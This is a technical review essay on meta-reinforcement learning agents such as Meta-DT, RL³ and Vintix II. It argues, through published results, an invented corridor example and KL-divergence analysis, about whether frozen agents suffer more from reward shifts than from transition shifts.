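MAML adapts by gradient steps and still did worse than TrMRL, a frozen transformer, which is some evidence against the claim that frozen adaptation causes the failure under reward shifts. But the shift was mild. A robot that always ran at 3 m/s would miss these targets by only 0.5 m/s on average. In the harder half-cheetah test of Mendonca and colleagues, a robot that kept to its top training speed of 1.5 m/s would miss by 1.25 m/s. TrMRL could have beaten the other agents by running about as fast as it had ever run, without representing any target above 3 m/s. Melo's comparison also had no oracle trained on the higher speeds, so it ranks the agents but doesn't show how far the best one fell short.

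Like TrMRL, AMAGO (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) uses a transformer instead of a context encoder to read the agent's history. The main difference is that AMAGO trains off-policy, like PEARL, while TrMRL uses PPO. AMAGO's actor and critic share one transformer, and both of their losses train it. This makes it practical to train on long histories.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, trained a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to act in a similar way. In the game Frozen Lake, a player crosses a grid of tiles while avoiding holes, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. The model did not see the map. It read the tile numbers, moves and rewards of its earlier episodes as text and estimated the value of each possible move. The training data came from 250 maps with sides of 3 to 5 tiles.

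On 50 new maps of the same sizes, the agent initially reached the goal about 10% of the time, and its score then improved by about 900% with its weights frozen. On 50 larger maps, with sides of 6 or 7 tiles, it also improved with experience but had limited success. The larger maps change both the rewards and the transitions, since the goal, holes and edges are in new places, and they contain tile numbers that never appeared in training. They also require longer routes, which would make them harder for any agent. The lower scores therefore can't be attributed to the new goals alone.

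The agent's failures on maps of familiar size suggest another cause. Rentschler and Roberts found that it nearly always avoided the holes but often repeated one route until the episode ended, without exploring the rest of the map. It did this even though they replaced many of its moves in the first 20 episodes with random ones to force it to explore. If an agent has never reached the goal, its context contains only rewards of 0, and the goal could be at any location it has not visited. Even a perfect encoder could not work out which one.

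Rentschler and Roberts suspect that the training data are part of the cause. Training contexts mixed successful and unsuccessful episodes, whereas a new test context contains mostly failures. If so, the agent's early experience is unfamiliar even on maps from the training distribution.

### Agents trained to imitate

The next two methods replace the reinforcement learning objective with supervised learning. Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer on the learning histories of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, from its first poor episodes to its last good ones. The transformer learns to predict each action from everything before it, by minimising

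$$-\sum_t\log p_\theta(a_t\,|\,s_0,a_0,r_0,\ldots,s_t).$$

Because the algorithm was improving, the transformer can predict the algorithm's later actions well only if it continues the improvement. When the transformer acts in a new task and reads its own history, it should therefore improve from episode to episode with its weights frozen. Rentschler and Roberts note that it can need less experience than the algorithm it imitates.

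The transformer's layers again serve as the encoder. A transformer can predict the training histories well by recognising the task and reproducing how learning went in similar tasks, so it may not learn a general rule for improving that would also work on OOD tasks. The evidence so far is discouraging. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier agent, Vintix, which applied Algorithm Distillation to tasks from several domains, adapted well in its training tasks but had limited success on unseen ones.

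The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learns from optimal actions instead of histories. Each training example contains a state $s$, a set $C$ of transitions from one task, and the best action for $s$ in that task. The transformer learns to predict this action from $s$ and $C$. Rentschler and Roberts point out that training therefore requires an oracle, which many problems lack. Here "oracle" means a source of optimal actions, not an agent trained on the test tasks.

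If $C$ reveals the task only through its rewards and transitions, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is

$$p(a\,|\,s,C)=\sum_M b(M\,|\,C)\,\pi^*_M(a\,|\,s),$$

where $b(M|C)$ is the posterior probability of training task $M$ and $\pi^*_M$ is its optimal policy. Drawing an action from this distribution is the same as drawing a task from the posterior and taking the best action for it. DPT is thus another learned form of posterior sampling and, like PEARL, it ignores the order of the transitions.

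The formula can rule out actions that an OOD task requires. Suppose every training goal was north or east of the starting point. The best first move was then always north or east, so the formula gives no probability to a first step west, whatever the values of $b$. A real transformer only approximates the formula and may step west anyway, but its training doesn't encourage this.

### Meta-DT and the missing quarter of the circle

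Meta-DT puts an explicit context encoder back into an imitation-trained agent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-DT*, built it on the Decision Transformer, which learns from stored data to predict the next action from recent states and actions and the return it should still earn. Their encoder is a small recurrent network that reads the last few steps (four in most of the experiments) and outputs a latent $z$ of 16 numbers. It trains together with two decoders, which predict the reward and the next state:

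$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\big(r-\hat R(s,a,z)\big)^2+\big\|s'-\hat P(s,a,z)\big\|^2\right].$$

Wang and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train the transformer to imitate the actions in the data, with $z$ as an extra input.

Unlike VariBAD, Meta-DT keeps its decoders at test time. After each episode, it finds the short segment of its experience in the current task that the decoders predicted worst, and gives it to the transformer as a prompt. This prompt is meant to supply the evidence that $z$ failed to capture. On Ant-Dir, where a simulated ant must run in a target direction, Meta-DT scored 412 on new directions from the training range. Its score dropped to 369 without the prompt and to 290 without $z$, so the encoder mattered more than the prompt.

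Wang and colleagues also tested Meta-DT on a reward shift, training it on target directions from 0 to $1.5\pi$ and testing it on directions from $1.5\pi$ to $2\pi$. Meta-DT scored 412.67, compared with 412.00 when training covered the whole circle. The four other methods scored between 247 and 287 with the full range of directions. On the held-out quarter they scored between 142 and 282, with three below 210.

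Taken at face value, a frozen agent came through a reward shift with no loss at all. There are two reasons to discount the result somewhat. The first is the geometry of the test. Like the ant test of Mendonca and colleagues, it leaves a gap in a circle, and no test direction is more than 45 degrees from a trained one. Since the reward depends on the cosine of the angle between the ant's movement and its target, an ant that ran at its usual speed in the nearest trained direction would keep, on average,

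$$\frac{1}{\pi/4}\int_0^{\pi/4}\cos x\,dx\approx 0.90$$

of the reward for running.

The other reason is that the training data came from policies that scored only a third to a half as much as an expert. When 30% of the data came from experts, Meta-DT scored 908 on directions from the training range. A score of 412 may therefore be close to the most an imitator can get from the weaker data, and this ceiling could hide a loss of accuracy in the unfamiliar directions.

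The drop among the other methods is harder to dismiss, because running in the nearest trained direction would have reduced their performance by only about 10%. Wang and colleagues attribute Meta-DT's success to structure that all the tasks share, such as the ant's mechanics and its skill at walking. This explains why Meta-DT's predictions of next states would still be accurate, but not how its encoder recognised a target direction absent from training, which was the only thing that changed in this test.

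### RL³: adding Q-values to the history

Bhatia and colleagues tried to make RL² more robust by giving it the results of ordinary reinforcement learning as an extra input. The optimal action-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

In each new task, their agent, RL³, does the following:

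1. It starts with empty tables for the current task.
2. After each step, it updates its estimates of the average rewards and transition probabilities from what it has observed.
3. It treats these estimates as the true MDP and applies the equation above repeatedly, a procedure called value iteration, to obtain a Q-estimate for each action in each state.
4. It gives the network the Q-estimates for the current state and the number of times it has tried each action there, along with the usual history.

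The network receives the highest Q-estimate and each action's advantage, which is its Q-estimate minus the highest one. This might help when goals are unfamiliar. Suppose, for example, that an agent stands in a corridor next to the goal. Entering the goal earns 100 and ends the episode, and every other step earns −1. With $\gamma=1$, the Q-value of stepping into the goal is 100. Stepping away earns −1, coming back earns another −1, and entering the goal then earns 100, for a total of 98. The advantages are therefore 0 and −2. If the goal were on the other side, the two advantages would swap, but the inputs would still be of a familiar kind, and taking the action with advantage 0 would still lead to the goal.

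RL³ is only partly a black-box agent. Its network stays frozen, but value iteration works on any small MDP whether or not it resembles the training tasks. Bhatia and colleagues prove that, as the Q-estimates converge, the highest of them approaches the value of acting optimally under uncertainty about the task:

$$\Big|\max_a Q^t(s,a)-\bar V^*(b)\Big|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every } t\ge\kappa,$$

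where $\bar V^*(b)$ is that optimal value for belief $b$, and $\kappa$ is a time that depends on the tolerance $\epsilon$. From then on, the agent could ignore its history and simply pick the action with the highest estimate. But the proof is about the inputs, not about what the network does with them. Bhatia and colleagues let the network learn for itself how much to rely on the Q-estimates, and it learns this on the training tasks. The estimates also converge only if the agent explores enough.

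Q-values are also good evidence about which task the agent is in. If two tasks have the same transition function, rearranging the equation gives

$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a'),$$

so the tasks have identical Q-values only if they have identical rewards. A reward shift therefore always changes the Q-values. Changed transitions can leave them the same, for instance if an action now leads to a different state of equal value, but such coincidences are rare. Bhatia and colleagues compared all pairs among 50,000 small random MDPs, with three ways of generating them. At most about one pair in nine million had Q-values that nearly matched.

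### How RL³ and RL² did on altered tasks

Bhatia and colleagues compared RL³ with an improved RL², which used a transformer in place of the recurrent network. Their main OOD tests took place on a grid of 13 by 13 tiles. The agent starts in the centre and has to find a goal among obstacles. On an ordinary tile, a step costs 1 and has a 20% chance of slipping sideways. On a wet tile the agent always slips, and entering one costs 2. There are also danger tiles, which cost 100 and end the episode, and warning tiles around them that cost 10. The positions of all these vary from task to task in training. The altered grids change one setting at a time, and the 2024 version of the paper gives these returns for RL²:

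| Grid | What is different | What changed | RL² return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Nothing | 584 |
| Dense | Longer obstacles | Transitions | 384 |
| Deterministic | No slipping on ordinary tiles | Transitions | 960 |
| Corner | Goal always in a corner | Mainly rewards | 319 |
| Watery | More wet tiles | Both | 513 |

A black-box agent lost about a third of its return on the dense grid, which is a transition shift. This counts against the claim that such agents cope when transitions change. However, the return rose by 64% on the deterministic grid, which is also a transition shift. Longer obstacles make the dense grid harder for any agent, while the absence of slipping makes the deterministic grid easier. These are raw returns with no oracle's score for comparison, so they do not separate a grid's difficulty from the agent's failure to adapt to it.

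The corner grid produced the largest loss, but it is not strictly a reward shift, so the result doesn't clearly support the claim about rewards. In training, the goal was always at least 8 steps from the centre, not counting detours around obstacles. The corners are 12 steps away, so training could have placed the goal there, although only four of the 60 eligible tiles are corners. The test therefore uses only tasks that were rare in training. It also makes the journeys longer, which would lower even a perfect agent's return.

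According to the 2023 version of the paper, RL³ outscored RL² on all of these grids and on another with more danger tiles, which changes both rewards and transitions. But RL³ was already well ahead on the standard grid, so its higher scores on the altered grids do not show that the changes hurt it less. On the watery grid, both agents lost roughly the same number of points. On the deterministic grid, RL³ gained 80% more than RL², probably because Q-estimates converge faster when fewer outcomes are random. The Q-estimates made RL³ a better agent, but these results are weak evidence that they made it more robust to unfamiliar tasks.

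The 2023 version also reports tests on two simpler kinds of task. In the first, which changes only the rewards, the agent chooses repeatedly among five slot machines with different probabilities of paying out. These probabilities came from a different distribution than in training, and after 500 choices RL² had earned 430 and RL³ 435. In the second, the agent acts in random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, whose transitions were more predictable in the test than in training. RL³ did slightly better than RL² with up to 500 steps per task. Over longer periods, RL³ kept improving while RL² got worse.

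Neither of these tests requires much extrapolation. Training on the slot machines covered every probability between 0 and 1. In the random MDPs, the transition probabilities came from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which can produce any set of probabilities, so the test only made some sets more common. The growing gap also appeared on tasks from the training distribution, which suggests that RL² had trouble with long histories whether or not the task was unfamiliar.

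RL³'s value iteration needs a table of states, so the agent can't run on robots like the half-cheetah without some approximation. Bhatia and colleagues tried a coarse version that merged pairs of neighbouring tiles. This version kept about 90% or more of RL³'s score and added only 10% to RL²'s computation time, whereas the full version doubled it. They did not test continuous states, which most of the reward-shift experiments involve.

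### Does wider training make agents extrapolate?

More recent agents train on far more varied tasks. Vintix II (Polubarov et al., 2026) is a DPT with 928 million parameters. It was trained on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot control, driving and the heating and cooling of buildings, and tested on another 46 held-out tasks. Robots and other systems with different sensors and controls have separate input and output layers but share one transformer.

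Polubarov and colleagues scale scores so that a random policy gets 0% and the expert that supplied the training actions gets 100%. They first gave the agent 2,500 transitions of expert behaviour from each held-out task. It scored 102% in driving, 100% and 92% in two of the control domains, and 78% in managing buildings' energy use. It beat the original Vintix by 63 percentage points on the held-out Meta-World tasks and by 4 points on robot tasks with altered parameters. The Meta-World tasks change both the rewards and the transitions, while the altered parameters probably change only the transitions. However, the two gains aren't a fair comparison of reward shifts with transition shifts, because the tasks also differ in difficulty.

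An agent with expert examples in its context doesn't have to find the rewarding states for itself, so Polubarov and colleagues repeated the test with an empty context. Scores were about the same in eight of the ten domains but lower on Meta-World and on a set of tasks for two robot hands. They conclude that such agents are good at using what is in their context but still limited at exploring, much as Rentschler and Roberts found on Frozen Lake. They add that other researchers consider it unrealistic to solve the held-out Meta-World tasks without extra information.

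As the agent's context grew from nothing to 500 transitions, its distribution of actions became steadily narrower, as it would under posterior sampling. As with PEARL, however, a narrower distribution is not necessarily more accurate.

When the training set is this broad, it is hard to tell which held-out tasks are OOD. Vintix II scored 85% with an empty context on Meta-World's training tasks with new goal positions, but only the goals were new, and the agent had seen many of that kind. A building with an unfamiliar combination of weather and equipment may likewise lie between buildings in the training set. The improvement over Vintix also does not isolate the effect of wider training, because Polubarov and colleagues changed the training method and the way the agent outputs actions as well as the data.

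DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, from 2023, raises the same problem on a larger scale. It is a transformer trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated 3D world, where a program generates an enormous number of tasks with different goals and different rules for what happens when objects touch. Rentschler and Roberts describe it as adapting to complex tasks about as quickly as people do. But the new test tasks used the same kinds of worlds, goals and rules as the training tasks, so they were unseen but mostly not OOD. Success on them is evidence that the agent can interpolate within a very large space of tasks.

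This may be enough for many practical purposes, because the agent never has to extrapolate if designers can generate training tasks that surround everything it will meet. But it does not show whether the agent could cope with a reward function outside the training range.

A small experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that other factors matter more than the number of training tasks. They trained Meta-DT on 15, 30 and 45 tasks drawn from the same range and tested it on new tasks from that range. The score on Ant-Dir rose from 389 to 412, but on half-cheetah speeds it fell from −85 to −99. A direct test of extrapolation would widen the training in every respect except one. For example, it could add new robots, terrains and goals while keeping every target speed below 3 m/s, then test the agent at 4 m/s. If scores at 4 m/s rose as this variety increased, wider training would be helping the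 agent extrapolate. If they rose only once training included faster speeds, wider training would just be bringing more tasks inside the training range.

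## The argument and its premises

The experiments so far seldom changed only the rewards or only the transitions, so they cannot settle why an agent failed. The usual explanation blames unfamiliar states. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When the reward function changes, good behaviour leads to states that the agent did not visit in meta-training.
2. The context encoder misreads experience from those states, or the policy responds badly to the encoder's output.
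3. When the transition function changes, the agent's observations remain largely familiar.
4. Therefore, reward shifts do more harm than transition shifts.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that a frozen agent will fail under a reward shift. Premise 3 implies that a transition shift produces few inputs that the encoder would handle incorrectly. This does not quite show that the agent will cope, because its usual actions may stop working even if all its observations resemble those from training.

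The argument combines narrower statements from several papers, most of which treat the two kinds of shift alike. No single paper appears to make the argument in full.

Premise 2 has the clearest sources. Lee and Chung (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture*, give two reasons why agents that rely on a context struggle with OOD tasks. The encoder may not generalise to an unseen task, and even if it does, a policy that never trained on the resulting latent cannot interpret it. Their experiments vary only the rewards, but neither reason depends on the shift being in the rewards. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, focus on the policy. They argue that a task beyond the training range produces a latent outside the training support, and that a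 better encoder does not close this gap. The gap even widens if the encoder packs the training latents more tightly. Their tasks can differ in rewards or in transitions, so on their account both kinds of shift should cause trouble.

Two other papers also draw no distinction between reward shifts and transition shifts. Mendonca and colleagues point out that a fully learned adaptation procedure has no guarantees on any kind of unfamiliar input. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, write that meta-trained policies perform poorly when either the rewards or the transitions shift at test time.

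Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, come closest to premise 3. They point out that different physical parameters can produce similar transitions in the states an agent visits, but they treat this as something to measure in each environment because it is true of only some changes.

*NoRML* (2019) reports the opposite asymmetry for MAML, a gradient-based method, which adapts well to tasks that differ in their rewards and less well to tasks that differ in their dynamics. A likely reason is that MAML's gradient steps rely on rewards, which reflect a new goal directly but reflect new dynamics only through their effect on the return. The finding concerns which differences between tasks MAML can handle, and the tasks need not be out of distribution. Still, it suggests that whether reward shifts or transition shifts do more harm may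 depend on how the agent adapts.

### A corridor with four altered tasks

In a small invented example, an agent moves along a corridor of eleven cells, numbered −5 to +5, and starts each 20-step episode in cell 0. At each step it can try to move left, try to move right, or stay. A move fails with probability 0.1, which leaves the agent where it was. The agent observes its cell number, and it earns a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the goal cell and 0 for every other step. In meta-training, the goal is equally likely to be at +3, +4 or +5.

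The best strategy for these tasks is for the agent to walk right until it receives a reward and then stay. The three goals lie along one path, so the agent loses nothing by not knowing which goal is the correct one. If the goal is at +4, the agent needs $4/0.9\approx4.4$ steps on average to reach it. It earns a reward on the step that reaches the goal and on every later step, so its expected return is about $21-4.4=16.6$.

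Suppose that meta-training has produced a frozen agent that follows this strategy. Early in training, when its actions were still nearly random, it also wandered to the left of the start, but it never found a reward there. Four test tasks each change one thing:

- **Case A** moves the goal to −4.
- **Case B** keeps the goal at +4 but makes moves fail with probability 0.3.
- **Case C** keeps the goal at +4 but swaps the controls, so that the command "right" moves the agent left.
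- **Case D** moves the goal to +2.

A and D are reward shifts, and B and C are transition shifts. The table compares the frozen agent with an agent that knows the task from the start. The frozen agent's returns in A and C are based on its not finding a new way to behave, an assumption the next paragraphs discuss.

| Task | Best route | Frozen agent's route | Best return | Frozen agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
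| Training, goal at +4 | 0 to +4 | 0 to +4 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| A: goal at −4 | 0 to −4 (new cells) | 0 to +5 | 16.6 | 0 |
| B: more failed moves | 0 to +4 | 0 to +4 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| C: swapped controls | 0 to +4 | 0 to −5 (new cells) | 16.6 | 0 |
| D: goal at +2 | 0 to +2 | 0 to +2, or on to +5 | 18.8 | 18.8 or 1.1 |

Cases A and B fit the argument. In A, the new reward requires crossing unfamiliar cells, and the agent earns nothing. In B, reaching +4 takes about 5.7 steps instead of 4.4, but the agent passes through the same cells and has seen moves fail before. Its return drops by about 8% even though it still behaves optimally.

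Case C is a transition shift that contradicts premise 3. The agent's first successful move puts it in cell −1, and if it keeps pressing "right" it ends up against the left-hand wall. The best command in cell 0 is now the opposite of the one it learned. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) makes the general point that a hidden change in the dynamics alters which trajectories are feasible, and so alters the optimal behaviour. A policy that has no memory and cannot observe gravity therefore cannot be optimal under both low and high gravity. The reversed joints in Mendonca and colleagues' experiments are a more complicated version of case C.

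Case D is a reward shift that contradicts premise 1. The goal at +2 is OOD because no training task had it, but the agent walked through that cell in every training episode, so only the reward there is new. If the network has learned to stay wherever it receives a reward, it stays at +2 and earns 18.8, the best possible return. If it has learned that only +3, +4 and +5 can be goals, it walks on and collects about 1.1. Both networks would behave identically in training, so we could not tell from the training scores which one we had.

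### How an agent can fail without leaving familiar cells

In case A of the table, the best route is unfamiliar but the agent's own route is familiar, and case C is the reverse. This difference matters because the encoder's only input is the agent's own experience. Premise 1 is about good behaviour, whereas premise 2 requires that the agent has entered the new states.

In case A, the frozen agent walks right and finds nothing at +3 or +4, which leaves +5 as the only training goal still possible. Then it finds nothing at +5. This history has probability zero under every training task, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and the result is undefined.

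A trained network still produces some output, and it might well stay at +5, because in training this was always the correct choice after finding nothing at +3 and +4. It then earns 0 for the whole episode without entering a cell to the left of the start. Every state it visited was familiar, but the history of finding no reward at +3, +4 or +5 was new, because in training one of those cells always contained a reward.

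PEARL processes transitions one at a time, so even less of this experience is new to it. In training, a step into +3 gives no reward when the goal is at +4 or +5. A step into +5 gives no reward when the goal is at +3 and the agent has sampled a latent that takes it past the goal. Each transition in case A therefore also occurs in training. PEARL's posterior would narrow as usual, although the transitions together rule out every training goal.

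Lee and Chung describe the same difficulty on a larger grid, with 18 cells for the training goals and 27 other cells for the test goals. The best strategy there is to search the training cells first, then the remaining cells if the goal isn't found. They think an agent trained only on the training goals is unlikely to search the remaining cells efficiently.

Even with a perfect search of the corridor, an agent that walked to +5, turned round and went to −4 would need 14 successful moves, or about 15.6 steps, which leaves a return of about 5.4. The frozen agent loses 16.6 points in case A. About 11 of these are lost by looking in the wrong place first, and any agent with the same prior would lose them too. The remaining 5.4 are lost by not turning round, and better adaptation could recover only these in the first episode.

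Premise 2 matters if the agent does go left, perhaps because its actions are partly random. When it reaches −4, it receives a reward of 1, which never happened there in training. The encoder might output the latent for +4, because that is the task in which the agent used to find rewards after four moves, and the agent would then walk away from the goal. Or the encoder might output a new latent, which the policy was never trained on. But unfamiliar states don't guarantee failure, because an agent that learned to stay wherever it receives a reward would do well at −4 too.

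### Comparing the experience that two tasks produce

Mathematics can partly answer whether reward shifts and transition shifts differ in principle. Let $h_t=(s_0,a_0,r_0,\ldots,s_t)$ be the agent's history at step $t$. With its weights frozen, an agent is a single fixed rule $\pi(a|h_t)$ that gives the probability of each action after each history. This is true of a recurrent network, a transformer and VariBAD, and also of PEARL if one averages over the latents it might draw.

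Let $\rho$ be the distribution of starting states, and let $R_M(r|s,a,s')$ now stand for the probability of each reward in task $M$. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ steps is

$$p_M(\tau)=\rho(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t|h_t)\;P_M(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\;R_M(r_t|s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Now compare a training task $M$ with a test task $M'$ that has the same starting states. In the ratio of the two probabilities, each factor $\pi(a_t|h_t)$ appears once above the line and once below it. The same agent with the same history chooses each action with the same probability, whichever task it is in. The action terms therefore cancel, and so does $\rho$:

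$$\log\frac{p_{M'}(\tau)}{p_M(\tau)}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\log\frac{P_{M'}(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{P_M(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}+\log\frac{R_{M'}(r_t|s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})}{R_M(r_t|s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})}\right].$$

The average of this quantity over trajectories from the test task is the KL divergence between the two distributions of experience:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{M'}\|p_M)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_{M'}}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{M'}\|P_M\big)_{s_t,a_t}+\mathrm{KL}\big(R_{M'}\|R_M\big)_{s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}}\Big],$$

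where the subscripts show the point at which to compare the two functions. In a reward shift the transition terms are zero, and in a transition shift the reward terms are zero. Otherwise the two kinds of shift enter in the same way.

In case B, each attempted move contributes

$$0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.1}+0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.9}\approx0.15$$

nats. (A nat is a unit of information, and the outcome of a fair coin toss carries 0.69 of them.) The agent attempts about 5.7 moves on its way to +4, so the whole episode contributes about 0.88 nats. An observer who had to decide between the two failure rates would, on a typical episode, find the evidence favouring the correct one by a factor of only $e^{0.88}\approx2.4$.

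In cases A, C and D the divergence is infinite, because the agent experiences something that has zero probability in every training task. In A it finds no reward at any of the three training goals, in C it moves in the wrong direction, and in D it gets a reward at +2. Yet the frozen agent may earn nothing in A and C, while earning the best possible return in D. The divergence measures how easily an observer could tell two tasks apart, not how much harm the change does.

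The derivation also does not depend on the network being frozen. An agent that takes gradient steps on its own data, as MAML does, still follows a fixed rule from histories to actions, although the rule is more complicated because it includes the weight updates. The action terms cancel for this agent too, so the decomposition gives no reason to expect reward shifts to hurt frozen agents in particular.

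### What the information-theoretic bounds cover

The same sum appears in the most directly relevant theory. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Xingtu Liu bounds the gap between an agent's average return on its training tasks and its expected return on tasks from another distribution. For independently sampled training tasks and rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

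$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\left[\sqrt{D(P\|Q)}+\sqrt{\frac{I(\theta;M_{1:n})}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i} I(\phi_i;M_i|\theta)}{n}}\right].$$

Here $D(P\|Q)$ is the KL divergence of the training environment from the test environment, $n$ is the number of training tasks, $\theta$ are the meta-trained weights, and $\phi_i$ are the parameters of the policy adapted to task $M_i$. The mutual information $I(\theta;M_{1:n})$ measures how much the weights depend on the particular tasks sampled in training, and its contribution shrinks as $n$ grows. The last term measures how much information each adapted policy retains about its own task, and it remains even with infinitely many tasks. The divergence term does not shrink with $n$ either, so more training tasks of the same kind cannot remove the part of the bound that comes from the shift.

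Liu then splits the divergence into its parts:

$$D(P\|Q)\le D(\rho\|\rho')+(H+1)\max_{s,a}\Big[D\big(\mathcal P(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,\mathcal P'(\cdot|s,a)\big)+D\big(r(s,a)\,\|\,r'(s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $H+1$ is the number of steps in an episode, $\mathcal P$ and $r$ describe the transitions and rewards in training, and the primes mark the test environment. The action terms cancel in the proof as they do above, although Liu assumes a policy that depends only on the current state once it has adapted to the task. The sum uses the worst state and action anywhere in the environment, whether or not the agent ever goes there. In case A, the reward at −4 would count against an agent that never leaves the right-hand side.

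KL divergence makes this split possible because the divergence of a whole trajectory is the sum of the divergences of its steps. Liu contrasts it with total variation distance, which earlier bounds used and which does not split this way. But KL divergence has no upper limit. A return cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ when rewards are at most 1, so the bound is uninformative once $D(P\|Q)$ reaches one half. In case B the transition part alone is about $20\times0.12=2.3$, where 0.12 is the divergence per move with training and test exchanged. The bound is therefore uninformative even for a shift that leaves the agent behaving optimally, and in the other three cases it is infinite.

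Because the divergences can be unbounded, Liu derives another bound for the case where the test tasks are a strict subset of the training tasks. None of those test tasks is out of distribution by Xiong and colleagues' definition. The bound suggests that extra training tasks may not help unless the number of tasks relevant to the test also grows.

A third bound, for an agent that adapts by gradient steps with added noise, contains the same divergence term, so these results do not show that gradient adaptation copes better with a shift than frozen adaptation does. They also do not rank the two kinds of shift. The split identifies which component of a shift weakens the guarantee. Liu makes the stronger claim that it can identify which component is behind the generalisation error, but an agent can do well where its guarantee is weak, as the frozen agent does in case B.

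### Where an asymmetry could come from

If rewards and transitions enter the divergence in the same way, any greater harm from reward shifts must have another cause. The reward shifts in experiments may be larger, but the sizes of reward and transition shifts are hard to compare. Suppose rewards have Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a shift changes the mean reward in some state by $\Delta$. Each visit to that state then adds $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ to the divergence. Multiplying every mean reward by ten without changing the noise makes this amount a hundred times larger, even though the best behaviour stays the same.

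Transition changes also vary greatly in size. Smirnov and colleagues measured how much knowing the hidden parameter of the dynamics improved prediction of the next state on a small grid. In one version, the parameter was the probability that an action fails, as in case B, and it ranged from 0 to 0.9. Knowing it improved the prediction by 0.062 nats, averaged over all positions, directions and actions. In another version, a hidden wind pushed the agent after each move, and knowing the wind improved the prediction by 0.871 nats, about 14 times as much. These figures compare tasks within one distribution, not training tasks with test tasks, and they don't measure returns. They do show that knowing only that the transitions changed is not enough to predict whether experience stays familiar.

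The asymmetry might also come from support, since a shift may produce experience that had zero probability in training. The support of whole trajectories barely distinguishes the two kinds of shift. In a simulator with deterministic rewards and transitions, either kind makes the divergence infinite as soon as the agent encounters the change. Premise 1 concerns only the support of the states, which does differ between the two kinds of shift because of how the policy responds to rewards.

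Suppose an agent ignored its rewards and chose its actions from past states and actions only. Summing $p_M(\tau)$ over all possible rewards would then remove $R_M$ from the formula:

$$p_M(s_{0:T},a_{0:T-1})=\rho(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t|s_{0:t},a_{0:t-1})\,P_M(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

A reward shift would leave the distribution of visited states unchanged, but a transition shift could still change it, because $P_M$ remains in the formula. A new reward function can therefore lead a frozen agent to new states only through the agent's reaction to the rewards it receives, whereas new transitions can take it there directly. Premises 1 and 3 suggest the opposite. In case C, the agent is in an unfamiliar cell after its first successful move. In case A, it reaches one only if it responds to the missing rewards by turning round, which is already a partial success at adapting.

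Premise 1 gets its plausibility from a different comparison, between the frozen agent in a training task and a good agent in the new task. These are two different policies, so the action terms no longer cancel. If $\pi'$ is the good policy for the new task, the divergence gains the term

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi'(\cdot|h_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|h_t)\big),$$

where the expectation is now over the good agent's trajectories in the test task. This term is zero in case B, where the old strategy is still the best one. It is infinite in cases A and C, where the best first action is one that the frozen agent never takes. In case D it depends on whether the agent has learned to stay at any reward it finds. In the corridor, then, the frozen agent's losses follow the change in the best actions, whether a new reward function or a new transition function caused it.

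How soon the agent receives evidence of the change also matters. In case C, the first successful move reveals that the controls are reversed. An agent that corrected itself at once would still earn about 14.3, compared with 5.4 for the perfect search in case A. But this advantage exists because the corridor's rewards are 0 almost everywhere. When the half-cheetah has to run at a new speed, its reward differs from the familiar one at nearly every step, so it has evidence of a reward shift from the start. If it responds by running faster than it ever did in training, it will also enter the unfamiliar states that premise 1 describes.

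## Whether a new reward takes the agent into unfamiliar states

Even if premise 1 is right that a new reward function requires the agent to visit unfamiliar states, a low return does not show whether the agent visited them. It may have entered the new states and acted badly there, or it may have stayed in familiar states and never found the reward, like the frozen agent in the corridor.

### The consistency experiments

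Xiong and colleagues compared frozen and gradient adaptation on the same reward shifts. Their question was whether a theoretical property called consistency matters in practice. A learning algorithm $f$ is consistent if, with unlimited data $\mathcal{D}$ from any task, its output for every input $x^*$ approaches the correct output $y^*$:

$$\lim_{|\mathcal{D}|\to\infty}f(\mathcal{D},x^*)\to y^*.$$

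In reinforcement learning, $f$ is usually a policy or a value function. By convention MAML counts as consistent, because it adapts by gradient descent, and RL² and VariBAD do not. The convention is loose, since deep reinforcement learning algorithms typically have no such guarantee, as Xiong and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore measured how well each agent did in practice, using a consistency score:

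$$c_{\text{score}}=\frac{R_{\text{adapted}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

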